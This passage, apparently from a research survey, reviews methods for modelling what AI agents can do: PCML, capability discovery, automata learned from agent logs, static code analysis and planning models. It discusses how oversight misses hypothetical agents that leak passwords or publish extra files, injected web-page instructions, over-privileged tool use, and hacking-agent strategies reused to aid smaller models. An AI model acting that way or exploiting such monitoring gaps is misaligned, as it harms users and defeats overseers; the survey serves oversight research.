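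An overseer could not have predicted any of this from the rules of the environment. Few people would guess that an agent can fetch a key from the far side of a grid but not a nearby one. The SayCan entry is useful because it describes what happens when the agent fails. A failure that lifts a whole tower could matter more than one that leaves the block in place.

But the entry does not explain the failure. The researchers found that the object detector often mistakes the yellow block for the green one when the two are close together. The learned model could include closeness as a condition only if the vocabulary had a predicate for it.

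### From learned rules to a readable summary

The table above is very easy for an overseer to read, but the researchers selected its contents. PCML itself returns the pessimistic model, which is much longer because its conditions list the complete states in which each set of outcomes was observed.

The file store with two files of fixed size has 80 combinations of a reachable state and an unmet intent to approve, back up or publish a file. With ten files, it has about 156 million. A full pessimistic model would have to cover every combination, even if the agent treated all files alike. Software could combine some entries, but it could not replace them with a general rule such as "publishes any small file" without making claims about untested states.

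Lifting is the usual way to shorten such a description. Bramblett and colleagues tried this in an earlier version, but the lifted models had poor variational distances. The MiniGrid agent could pick up the key from some quadrants but not from others with the same connections. A lifted rule treats these quadrants as equivalent, so it can't describe both kinds correctly.

This is a more serious problem for an overseer than a long document. If an agent's success depends on the particular object, a successful test with the report is weak evidence that the agent will succeed with the ledger. Perhaps finer predicates would explain the difference, since a quadrant contains many squares and the agent may behave differently in each. Or the agent may be inconsistent, in which case no short and accurate rule exists.

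To focus on achievable intents, the researchers also removed every rule that never achieved its intent, and every capability the agent had never achieved, before measuring the variational distance. Rules with occasional successes stayed, so the SayCan robot's 6% and 40% could both appear in the same rule. But agent D's rule for a large ledger without a back-up would be removed, even though the failed attempt leaves the ledger approved. The published scores therefore don't measure how well PCML describes what the agent does in situations where it always fails, which an overseer needs to know. After this filtering, a state in which the agent always fails would also look the same as one that PCML never tested, so an overseer should ask for the unfiltered model.

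Even an accurate description may not show whether an agent cannot do something or merely prefers not to. The planning program in the table can put block A on B, but does so only when C is unavailable. Bramblett and colleagues call distinguishing such preferences from constraints an open challenge. For example, if an agent always asked a manager for approval during the tests, the overseer would not know whether it could publish a file without asking.

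The experiments did not test whether people could understand or use the learned models. Verma and colleagues' earlier study of iCaML found that people could plan with six learned capabilities, but those capabilities had no probabilities and far shorter conditions.

### Small models and frontier planners

Success rates of 6% and 10% say little about current LLM agents, because stronger models are much better planners. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave LLMs 360 new planning tasks written in PDDL. The models had to write complete plans without using tools, and a program checked every step. The researchers then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string:

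| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-4.1, the full-sized version of the model in the MiniGrid agent, solved fewer than 6% of the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68%, more than any of the classical planners. Some of the plans had over 200 steps. When the names were replaced with random ones, Gemini recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, so previous exposure may have helped there. In the other four, it did nearly as well as with the original names.

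Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, are more sceptical. In their tests, 58.3% of the invalid plans broke a rule at the first action. On average, the LLMs' plans contained 3.55 executable actions, while the best plans had 9.47. The researchers conclude that there is no clear evidence that LLMs keep track of the state. Their models included Gemma 4 26B, which is small by current standards, and their findings probably apply less well to the strongest models in the table.

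Writing a plan is also easier than acting in an environment that may not respond as expected. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 327 retail tasks that required searching 1,665 tools for the ones they needed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in the SayCan robot, solved none of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.1%. When the researchers disabled enough tools to leave only the longest working route to each answer, GPT-5.4's success rate fell to 11.4%. Tools that failed without an error message hurt performance more than tools that reported an error.

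*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) directly compared planning with acting. The LLMs received tasks described in English, and a hidden PDDL model checked each step. The best result fell from 77.5% of solvable tasks when the LLM wrote a whole plan to 40% when it acted step by step, although a step-by-step agent could have written a plan first and then followed it. In the step-by-step version, one inapplicable action ended the attempt, yet the agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions.

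These systems also recognised impossible tasks in only 32 of 360 attempts. They used older models, such as GPT-4o, that were not trained for long reasoning, so newer agents may do better. But the result shows why an overseer needs rules about failed intents. An agent that cannot tell that a task is impossible will usually try something, and a capability model should describe what it tries.

Better planning might make capability models shorter, because an agent that reliably finds a working plan has fewer odd failures to record. Lifted rules may also fit its behavior better. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest a limit to this, because even a strong agent can become unreliable when its tools malfunction. A more capable agent can also produce more kinds of result, each of which PCML would have to test. The language models in PCML's experiments were all small, so the experiments do not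 show which effect would be larger.

### Automated Capability Discovery

An overseer may also want to know about abilities that nobody has thought to define. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, address this with a method called Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), in which one LLM, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject". The same model can play both parts. ACD repeats four steps:

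1. The scientist receives a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new family of tasks, written as a short program with instructions and a scoring method.
2. It tries to correct errors in the proposal and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. A program scores answers that it can check exactly, and an LLM judges the rest.

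After 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, ACD had collected 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, including puzzles, programming, law and creative writing. Each task cost about ten cents to create. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in sequence. The scientist then wrote a report that described each group of tasks, gave notable successes and failures, and summarised the subject's strengths and weaknesses.

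This covers far more than PCML's models of grids and blocks and requires no predicates or simulator. However, Lu and colleagues tested only single-turn text tasks. Such a test would not detect Agent C's publication of an extra file, because the subject has no files to publish.

The report also depends on the judgement of LLMs. People surveyed judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and the automatic scores mostly matched human ones (F1 score of 0.86), though agreement was lower on very difficult tasks. The automatic scoring accepted wrong answers more often than it rejected right ones, so the report may overstate what the subject can do. Overstating abilities is less dangerous than understating them when an overseer is looking for harmful abilities, but not when the overseer is deciding whether to rely on the agent.

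In one of the published successes, GPT-4o had to identify a solid object from three views. The front view shows a triangle 3 units high on top of a square with sides of 4 units, 7 units in total, but the side view is only 5 units high, so no object fits both views if they are taken literally. GPT-4o nevertheless described a pyramid, and the paper presents its answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. A program could have detected the contradiction if the task had been formally specified.

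PCML's rules have a precise meaning, so a tester can check each one against new runs, and a planner can use them to work out whether a series of requests might expose the ledger. A sentence such as "the model is good at managing files but sometimes misreads instructions" can't be used for either purpose. Lu and colleagues recommend ACD as a supplement to existing tests and still advise some manual review of the examples.

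The choice of scientist also affects the results. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist and GPT-4o still the subject, ACD found 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, many of them more abstract and unusual. Even after 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o as the scientist, about a fifth of its proposals were still new enough to keep. A topic's absence from the report is therefore weak evidence that the subject lacks the ability.

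*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) describes a related method with more targeted testing. An LLM divides a subject area into capabilities and writes tasks for each. The software then estimates a model's scores on untested capabilities from its scores on similar ones, and uses these estimates to select the next tests. This resembles PCML's search for informative queries, but the method produces a score for each capability and does not identify the conditions for success or the side effects.

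The two approaches could complement each other. For the file store, an LLM might propose asking an agent to publish the report without notifying anyone, a condition that none of the four predicates can describe. If the agent emailed the subscribers anyway, the overseer could add a predicate for emails and use PCML to measure when and how often the agent sends them.

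## Models recovered from the logs and code of LLM agents

PCML needs a simulator, and testing one agent can take thousands of attempts. An organisation that runs an LLM agent usually already has its logs, and often its source code. In 2026, several groups built models from these materials without querying the agent. The logs provide evidence of what an agent tends to do, and the code of what its tools allow.

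Researchers who start from logs mostly learn automata, which are state machines. LOCM builds one for each type of object, but these researchers use a single automaton to describe an agent's whole runs. In a probabilistic automaton, each transition between states has a probability.

### Merging states

Suppose the office store's log contains 40 runs in which an agent published one file. In 20 runs it ran approve, back-up, publish, and in the other 20 it ran back-up, approve, publish. A learner first arranges the runs in a tree that branches wherever two runs differ. This tree has a start node and two branches of three nodes each. It allows only the two recorded sequences, so the learner then merges nodes that seem to represent the same situation.

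Alergia, an algorithm from 1994, merges two nodes with the same label if runs continue from them in similar proportions. Suppose that n₁ runs pass through one node and f₁ of them continue with a certain command, and that the figures for the other node are n₂ and f₂. Alergia keeps the nodes separate if, for any command,

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| > √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

It then repeats the test for the nodes that follow. A smaller α requires stronger evidence of a difference, and 0.05 is a common choice.

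In the log, approve is always followed by back-up when it comes first and by publish when it comes second. The proportions therefore differ by 1, which is more than the right-hand side of about 0.61, so Alergia keeps the two approve nodes separate. It keeps the two back-up nodes separate for the same reason. It merges only the two publish nodes, where every run ends, and the finished automaton allows exactly the two orders in the log.

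A cruder rule merges all nodes reached by the same command. Here it would produce a single approve state, after which back-up and publish each follow half the time. This automaton predicts that a quarter of all runs consist of approve then publish, and another quarter of back-up then publish. Neither run ever occurred, and the store would reject both.

Alergia makes the same mistake when data are scarce. With only seven runs through each approve node, the right-hand side is above 1, so Alergia would merge the nodes even though they have no later steps in common.

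### ATLAS: the strategies of a hacking agent

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) applied Alergia to HackingBuddyGPT, an agent that does penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with permission to find its weaknesses. The agent ran on the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash. It started with an ordinary account on a vulnerable Linux machine and tried to gain full administrator access through shell commands. The researchers recorded 20 runs of up to 20 turns on each of 12 machines.

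Raw shell commands and their outputs rarely repeat exactly, so a tree built from them would offer little to merge. ATLAS therefore has an LLM translate them into a small alphabet:

1. The LLM reads the runs and proposes categories for the commands and outputs. An output category combines the value of the information with its subject, as in EXPLOITABLE_FILE.
2. It merges categories that mean roughly the same thing.
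3. It goes through each run again and assigns every command and its output to a pair of categories.

Alergia then learns one automaton for each machine. On one machine, a configuration error let the ordinary account run any command as administrator. The automaton shows that after discovering the error, the agent used it immediately only 30% of the time and otherwise ran unnecessary checks. It also shows that the agent often produced a malformed command after looking up user information. One transcript would not show how common either behavior was.

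Some of the automata are too large to read easily. The researchers reduced one from 57 states to seven by keeping only the shortest paths to success. They reduced another from 41 to seven by dropping unlikely transitions and collapsing groups of states among which the agent can cycle. One of the collapsed groups hid an important step, reading a file called admin_on_vac.txt. Both reduced automata also leave out behaviour that never leads to success, which is often what an overseer most wants to see.

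To test whether the automata contain useful knowledge, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used them to help two much smaller models attack the same machines. Each model made five attempts per machine with each kind of help:

| Help given | Successes in 60 attempts, Ministral 8B | Successes in 60 attempts, Ministral 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| The most common steps to success, taken directly from the automaton | 1 | 7 |
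| A strategy of two or three steps, written by a larger LLM from the automaton | 5 | 7 |
| A longer guide, written in the same way | 5 | 13 |
| One suggested step at a time, with software tracking the current state | 17 | 23 |

Step-by-step help worked best, probably because small models have trouble following long instructions. The automata evidently contain information about how to break into these machines. However, the only baseline was giving the models no help. Hints that an LLM wrote directly from the raw logs might have worked as well, so the experiment does not show how much the automata added.

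The translation is the weakest step, because one wrong category can cause errors in every later step. Small logs are also a concern. With α = 0.05, Alergia needs at least eight runs through each of two equally common nodes to keep them separate, no matter how much their continuations differ. In a log of 20 runs that branch early, it will often merge nodes only because they have the same label. In the case study, the researchers judged the automata by how useful they were to other models, not by how well they predicted new runs. They have not yet tested whether people understand the automata.

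### What a log without counterexamples can establish

A log contains only runs that happened, which limits what any learner can infer from it. Suppose an agent retries a failed publish command, and an overseer wants to know whether it ever gives up. The log contains runs with one, two and three retries. If the learner infers no limit when the true limit is five, no future run will expose the mistake. If it sets the limit at the highest number of retries seen so far, it will always be wrong about an agent that has no limit.

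E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner given only positive examples can be sure of eventually settling on the right answer in every case like this. A negative example, such as confirmation that six retries never happen, would correct the first mistake, but logs do not contain such confirmations.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by recovering only which activity can directly follow which, using the cruder merging rule described above. An activity is usually the name of a tool or a type of message. With 24 activities, there are at most 25 × 24 = 600 such pairs, counting the start of a run as a possible predecessor. Enough runs will reveal all the pairs that occur. The automaton for the retrying agent would have a loop on publish, which allows any number of retries, whether or not the agent has a limit.

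Suppose an agent's behaviour has r transitions, each of which appears in at least a share p of runs. The following number of independent runs N is enough to see them all with probability 1 − δ:

N ≥ (1/p) · ln(r/δ)

For SWE-agent, a coding agent with 51 transitions, Cho and colleagues set p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 and calculate that about 693 runs are needed. If the rarest transition appeared in one run in a thousand, the number would be about 6,900. Their method also deletes any transition that occurs only once in the whole log, unless it is the only way out of a state. This removes noise, but it could also remove the one case in which an agent backed up a file and then emailed it to an outside address.

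### Twelve datasets of agent runs

Cho and colleagues applied the method to twelve public datasets covering coding, web browsing, desktop work, customer service and other tasks. Each dataset had between 6 and 42 activities, and its automaton had one more state than it had activities. The number of activities is small partly because the researchers grouped actions together. For SWE-agent, they grouped 175 different commands into seven categories.

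On average, the automata allowed at least 99.7% of the steps in held-out runs. An automaton that permits everything would score 100% on this test, so the researchers also tested runs with the steps shuffled. On the eight datasets with real runs and usable outcome labels, the automata rejected at least 99.9% of the shuffled runs. They rejected fewer of the runs with a single step missing, between 61% and 98% depending on the dataset. This is a significant weakness for oversight, because an agent that skips an approval produces this kind of run.

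The automata predict the next step about as well as a table of how often each activity follows another, because they contain little else. Their average error across five datasets was 0.93 bits, compared with 2.44 bits for a prediction based only on how common each activity is. Methods that also used earlier steps reduced the error to about 0.73 bits, so the history that the merging rule discards is somewhat useful for prediction.

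In another experiment, GPT-4.1-mini predicted an agent's next activity using either an automaton or Agent Workflow Memory, a method that extracts typical sequences from successful runs. Its accuracy was 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points higher with the automaton on all eight datasets. Accuracy depended heavily on the automaton's format. On retail customer service tasks, it was 52.2% with the complete automaton, 52.9% with Agent Workflow Memory, and 65.1% with a short extract of the automaton that showed only the likely next steps. However, the researchers had used this dataset to choose the format. Overseers may also find an extract more useful than a full diagram, but nobody tested this on people.

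Cho and colleagues trained a classifier to predict failures from features such as how often a run visited each state, how many errors occurred there and how surprising its transitions were. On the eight real datasets, its scores for ranking failures above successes ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, where guessing gives 0.5. Whether the automaton allowed every step was almost useless for predicting failure. In the customer service datasets, successful and failed runs produced the same diagram and differed only in how often they used each transition.

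A simpler monitor, meant to stop failing SWE-agent runs early, is less convincing. It raised an alarm after 32% of a run on average, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. But 84.3% of all runs failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would have been right almost as often and had a slightly higher F1 score (0.914 against 0.904).

### Does the structure come from the tools or from the LLM?

The three customer service datasets contain runs by four LLMs with the same tools and tasks: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A single automaton built from all their runs allowed every step they took. Cho and colleagues conclude that the structure of an agent's behaviour depends more on the tools, tasks and prompts than on the LLM.

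The perfect score is weak evidence for this, because an automaton built partly from a model's own runs should allow most of what that model does. A more informative result is that an automaton built from one model's runs allowed, on average, between 96% and 99% of another's steps. The models still differed in how often they took each transition. The failure classifier's average score fell from 0.877 to 0.786 when it was tested on a different model from the one it was trained on. The comparison also varied only the LLM, and all four models date from 2025.

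An overseer should therefore not expect an automaton to change much when a developer replaces the LLM, even if the change matters. If agent A turned into agent C, most of the diagram would stay the same, and the main addition would be a transition from publish back to approve.

### What the code permits

Logs cannot show steps that a tool takes without recording them. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with two harmless-looking tools. One fetches news and stores its secret access token in a dictionary that the tools share. The other synchronises the user's preferences by sending the whole dictionary to a server, which leaks the token. Neither tool's description mentions this, and a log of tool names would show two ordinary calls.

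ACaM looks for such paths by static analysis, which examines source code without running it. It builds a graph of the agent's components and the channels between them, such as files, network calls and shared variables. It labels data as public, internal or secret and tracks the data through the graph. It also records 19 standard properties for each component, such as whether the component reads secrets or runs generated code. An LLM judges only what the code's structure does not settle, such as whether a condition checks a user's privileges, and it cannot overrule anything static analysis has established.

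The researchers annotated 24 agents by hand, ten real ones and 14 variants with planted leaks. ACaM's properties matched the annotations with an F1 score of 0.983, compared with 0.934 for static analysis alone. LLMs alone scored 0.814, even when the researchers picked the best of 12 configurations for each agent. LLMs usually found where a planted leak began and ended, but they failed to reconstruct the full chain of calls between those points 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM.

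In 43 unmodified agents, ACaM found 123 critical paths that could expose credentials or let an attacker run code. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 123 exist in the code, and built working attacks for ten critical or high-severity findings. Only an LLM confirmed the other paths, about 1,800 less severe ones, which is the weakest part of the results. Most of these less severe paths involve outside text that the LLM could treat as an instruction, a risk in almost any agent that reads such text. ACaM can also miss a leak if the program assembles a file's name while running, so finding no path does not prove that an agent is safe.

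### Permitted and exhibited capability

ACaM assumes that the LLM might call any available tool in any order, so its graph describes permitted capability, which is everything the agent's code and access rights would let it do. The automata describe exhibited capability, which is what the agent did in the recorded runs. Agents A, B and C have the same permitted capability if they differ only in their LLM or instructions, but only C has published both files.

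An agent's exhibited capability can change while its permitted capability stays fixed. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks that a tool with limited access could handle. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 chose a more powerful tool than necessary in fewer than 10% of cases, and some other models did so more often. Many agents switched to broader tools after a failure. An agent whose logs show no use of a powerful tool may therefore start using it when an ordinary tool fails.

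In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) found that labelling each tool with its level of access reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the switch to powerful tools until the ordinary ones had failed. Because the labels don't restrict what agents can do, the researchers recommend them only as a supplement to enforced limits.

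When deciding which tools to give an agent, an overseer is safer relying on what the agent's code permits than on what the agent has done in past runs, because the agent may not always behave as well as it has so far. But the overseer can learn very little this way about an agent with a general-purpose shell. HackingBuddyGPT's code lets it run any command that its account allows, and only its runs show which machines it can break into.

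### Preconditions and effects from developers

An action model of an agent's tools is another way to describe what the agent is permitted to do, and it can also control the agent directly. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) present CGAP, software that converts an agent's tool list into PDDL. CGAP turns each tool's required inputs, which most tool lists already give, into preconditions, and turns its outputs into effects. A weather forecast, for example, requires coordinates, which a city lookup supplies. An LLM turns the user's request into goals, and a classical planner finds the shortest sequence of tools that achieves them. Another LLM then chooses the actual calls, and ordinary software blocks any call whose preconditions are not met.

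A command's list of inputs leaves out many of the real conditions for running it. The publish command takes a file as its input, so CGAP would treat the command as available as soon as the user named a file. A developer would have to add the requirements for approval and a backup by hand. This is the weakest step for controlling an agent, because the model will be wrong if the developer forgets a rule.

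CGAP also does not record which object a fact is about. Once the agent has looked up Paris, coordinates count as available for Nice too, and the LLM has to infer that it needs a second lookup. If approval worked the same way, approving the report would satisfy the model's condition for publishing the ledger.

In tests with three LLMs on four benchmarks, CGAP beat an ordinary tool-calling agent in all 15 comparisons, by 5.1 to 28.9 percentage points. The benefit was clearest in tasks where a tool works only under certain conditions, such as a messaging tool that needs phone service. On these tasks, the ordinary agent scored 62.8 with the small model gpt-oss-20b. Adding the developers' rules to its prompt raised the score to 79.6, while enforcing the rules with CGAP raised it to 98.4.

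The planner mattered less with a stronger LLM. When GPT-5 mini wrote the plans itself in the same system, the results were almost as good on most measures. The planner still has an advantage for oversight, because if it searches every possibility and finds no plan, then no sequence of calls that passes the checks can complete the request. This holds only for the compiled model, and the researchers did not measure how often an exhaustive search finds no plan.

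Writing rules for hundreds of tools by hand would take a long time. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) instead uses LLMs to infer each tool's preconditions and effects from its documentation and records of its use. The agent then sees only the tool that these rules identify as the next one needed. In tests with 100 invented tools, agents completed 98.0% of tasks with the learned rules, 99.0% with the correct rules, and 77.5% when they could see every tool.

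Most of the records were of successful calls, so a learner that relied on them alone could again mistake small(f) for a precondition of publish. Documentation that describes the real requirements could prevent this, but Santra and colleagues cite studies in which the descriptions of 10% to 13% of tools did not match their code. *ToolGate* (2026) addresses part of this problem by also specifying a condition that each tool's result must meet. Its software checks that condition before updating its record of the state.

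### Automata and action models compared

An automaton is most useful when an agent repeats familiar work, because it contains the frequencies of what happened before. An action model contains no frequencies, but it can predict combinations that nobody has ever recorded. Questions about the office store show the difference:

| Question | Automaton learned from runs | Action model of the commands |
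|---|---|---|
| How often does agent B give up after an error? | An estimate from past errors | No information |
| Can a file become public if a manager has already approved it? | A prediction only if the log contains similar cases | Yes, after a back-up |
| What happens if the agent loses access to approve? | No basis for a prediction | Unapproved files can no longer become public |
| Will agent C publish an extra file? | An estimate, if the labels include file names | It is possible, but the model gives no probability |

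The condition in the last row matters because Cho and colleagues' labels contain the names of tools but not of files. C's six-step run would look the same as that of an agent whose user had asked it to publish two files, so an overseer could not tell from the automaton that anything had gone wrong. Adding file names to the labels would reveal the ledger, but a store with a thousand files would then need thousands of activities, and most transitions would be too rare to estimate. Lifted action models avoid this problem, and LOCM and SIFT can learn them from logs of actions alone. These models would still describe only the commands, so the overseer would need the log to find out which file the user had asked for and which ones C published.

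## When the vocabulary and the simulator are missing

PCML, iCaML and the Agent Interrogation Algorithm all need somebody else to supply a vocabulary and a simulator. For PCML, Bramblett and colleagues require finite lists of objects and predicates, and an abstraction function α that turns a raw state x into α(x), the set of predicates true in x. The tester must also be able to observe the whole state, and the simulator must be able to list the possible actions and return to any state it has already visited.

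Grid worlds and block puzzles meet these conditions because their programmers built them from lists of objects and properties. LLM agents usually work in a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or business software. In a shell, the agent can create a file called `report-v2`, which is not on the overseer's list of objects. The overseer could reserve some spare names, but the number of files has no fixed limit. A shell also accepts any text as a command, so no simulator can list the possible actions. PCML's initial random walk would consist of random text and produce little except error messages. On the web, a tester can see only what a site displays and cannot return the site to an earlier state.

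### Effects that no predicate describes

Suppose that the file store also has an edit command, and that agents F and G both tidy the report's text, approve the report, back it up and publish it. While editing, G also copies the store's administrator password into the report. The vocabulary consists of approved, backed-up, small and public, none of which describes the text of a file. If x_F and x_G are the raw states at the end of the two runs, then:

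α(x_F) = α(x_G) = {small(report), approved(report), backed-up(report), public(report)}

PCML learns only from states that α has already translated, so it learns the same model for both agents. More testing would not help, because 10,000 runs of G would add 10,000 copies of the same transition. Checking the model against new behaviour would not help either. Bramblett and colleagues translate the new behaviour with the same abstraction function, so G's model would get a perfect score. A log of tool names would also be identical for the two agents.

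PCML's guarantees require a vocabulary that can express the agent's true capability model. G satisfies this condition because the true model in the theorems is a set of transitions between abstract states, and G's transitions are exactly as simple as F's. The learned model is therefore correct about all four predicates, but it implies nothing about passwords.

An overseer who thinks of this problem can add a predicate, has-password(f), and use a scanner to evaluate it. The scanner's mistakes then enter the model. If it misses 5% of passwords at random, the model will give G a 95% chance of leaking one, which is close enough to the truth for most purposes. But if the scanner does not recognise this particular password's format, it will miss every leak, and the model will put the probability at zero. The concept classifiers of Sreedharan and colleagues and the LLM-made categories in ATLAS could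 fail in the same systematic way.

Even a simple predicate can be hard to evaluate. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark for agents on business tasks, describes a case in which the agent reported success and the result looked right to the user, but a stored field had the wrong type. An abstraction function that read only the screen would miss this error. Such errors can have real consequences because, for example, some programming languages treat the text "false" as true when it is stored as text, since it is not empty.

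The source of the overseer's abstraction function also matters. In the SayCan experiment, PCML used the same function as the agent's controller. If a shared function wrongly marked a file as approved, the agent would publish it and the overseer's records would show nothing unusual.

### Hidden state that looks like chance

G's password does not affect what happens next, but other things missing from the vocabulary do. Write s for the abstract state, c for the capability, s′ for the resulting state and h for everything else that influences the result. Then:

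P(s′ | s, c) = Σₕ P(h | s) · P(s′ | s, c, h)

The learner estimates the left-hand side. But P(h | s) depends on how often each hidden condition came up during the tests, so the estimate partly describes the tests rather than the agent.

An LLM agent's memory holds much of h. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, list three forms of this memory: text in the model's context window, text the software retrieves from elsewhere, and long-term memory that lasts between sessions. Suppose that in 20% of the test conversations the user has asked the agent not to publish anything before Friday, and the agent always obeys. Every test starts from {small(report)}, so PCML records an 80% chance of publication.

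An overseer might conclude that the agent is unreliable and have it try twice, expecting both attempts to fail only 4% of the time. But the second attempt in a conversation always has the same result as the first, so both would fail 20% of the time. With a predicate for the user's request, the model would have two rules, one with probability 1 and the other with probability 0.

This kind of error is more dangerous when somebody else controls the hidden condition. Suppose one web page in a thousand contains text telling the agent to publish the ledger, and the agent complies. The learned model will show a 0.1% risk, but anyone who can edit a page the agent reads can raise the risk to 100%. A predicate such as contains-instructions(page) would separate these pages from the rest. But evaluating it requires a judgement about language, and an attacker would try to word the text so that the evaluator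 misses it.

Business software adds hidden state because it reacts automatically to changes. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a system with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, built on ServiceNow, a platform for managing companies' IT. In one example, an agent assigns equipment to an employee. One workflow lowers the employee's clearance level if they now have more than three items, and another then removes any items that the new level does not allow. The agent receives only messages that its assignments succeeded. In another example, the audit log for an update lists 88 changes in four database tables.

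The researchers gave agents 50 long tasks with constraints, first with ordinary tool responses and then with audit logs of every database change. With the logs, GPT-5.1 completed seven tasks without breaking a constraint, up from one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 15, up from two. Newer agents may be better at guessing what the workflows do. But a tester has the same problem, because an abstraction function that read only the tool responses would miss the removed equipment. Gupta and colleagues note that audit logs are expensive and slow and often require special access. A company could probably arrange that access for its own agents, but an outside auditor might not get it.

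### Learning the vocabulary

Robotics researchers have worked for more than a decade on methods that let robots construct their own symbols. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) describes a robot that acquires a set of skills and then constructs symbols for planning with them. The symbols define a simpler problem, in which the robot can learn higher-level skills and repeat the process. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) and *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (2026) continue this line of work.

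According to *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025), the common aim of methods that start from given skills is to learn symbols for planning with those skills. This is a problem for oversight because a planning vocabulary can leave out predicates for harms that do not hinder the agent, which an overseer especially needs. A distinction is useful for planning if it helps to predict whether a later action will work. Such a method could discover backed-up(f), because publish fails without a back-up, but nothing would lead it to discover has-password(f), because every command in the store works the same way whether or not a file contains a password.

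The vocabulary would also change with the agent. Konidaris points out that adding new skills must produce a new representation. If a developer gave the agent another tool, the overseer might have to interpret a new set of symbols before comparing the agent's abilities with what it could do at the last check.

### Asking an LLM for the vocabulary

An LLM trained on text about leaked passwords might suggest the missing predicate. *ExoPredicator* (2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose predicates from records of a robot's behaviour, but it assumes that the recorded state already contains every feature needed to evaluate any relevant predicate. In the file store, has-password(f) would be useful only if the state included the text of every file.

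Most published error rates are for translating descriptions into PDDL, which is easier than deciding what to describe. In *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*, Vyas, Graux and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models received a domain's predicates and actions and had to write a start state and goal in PDDL from an English description. Over 13,203 tasks, the best model produced an equivalent problem only about 32% of the time. GPT-4o-mini was best at producing valid syntax but among the worst at getting the meaning right.

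These models are now old. The best of them wrote valid plans for only 17% of 160 problems, far below the strongest models that Corrêa and colleagues tested later. Error rates for writing PDDL have probably fallen too. The difference between valid syntax and correct meaning still matters, because software can check the syntax, but checking the meaning requires a correct model or tests.

Tests can also miss mistakes. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026), models' attempts to correct faulty domain descriptions ranged from perfect repairs to complete failures. In the Hiking domain, a model with 20 billion parameters passed every test, although its repair had a precision of only 60% and a recall of 75%.

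Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025), in *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, reviewed about 80 papers and found that constructing a whole domain is harder than specifying a single task, and that even for single tasks, many current methods require users to describe each predicate in detail. They also warn that generating only one domain may miss some of the constraints users care about, and recommend generating several candidates. This seems useful for oversight too, because comparing several lists of predicates is an easy way to find omissions. But if the same LLM produced every list, they might all omit the same predicate.

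The instructions given to the LLM matter too. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) defines a domain's predicates as those describing "the essential properties of the environment". The password is not essential for a planner that has to get the report published, so an LLM given this definition might leave it out.

A method with a fixed vocabulary can even discard an LLM's good suggestions. Babu and Iyer's Contract2Tool accepts only effects from a predefined list. If the LLM noticed that a tool copies passwords, but the list had no entry for this, Contract2Tool could not add the effect to the tool's description. The software keeps a separate count of terms it cannot match, and an overseer could read through those terms for signs of missing predicates.

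### Sandboxes as simulators

A simulator is easier to obtain than a vocabulary. An agent that works in a shell can run in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose state other software can save and restore. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a sandbox that restores files and the memory of running programs together. Restoring only the files could leave a program working with contents that no longer exist. DeltaBox saves time by recording only what has changed since the last snapshot. It takes 10.83 milliseconds to save a state and 1.86 milliseconds on average to restore one, compared with 1,072 and 425 milliseconds for E2B, another sandbox.

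These speeds are more than enough for PCML. The 20 queries that end a run, with 25 repetitions each, need about 500 resets, which would take one second with DeltaBox and three and a half minutes with E2B. The agent's own attempts would take far longer than the resets.

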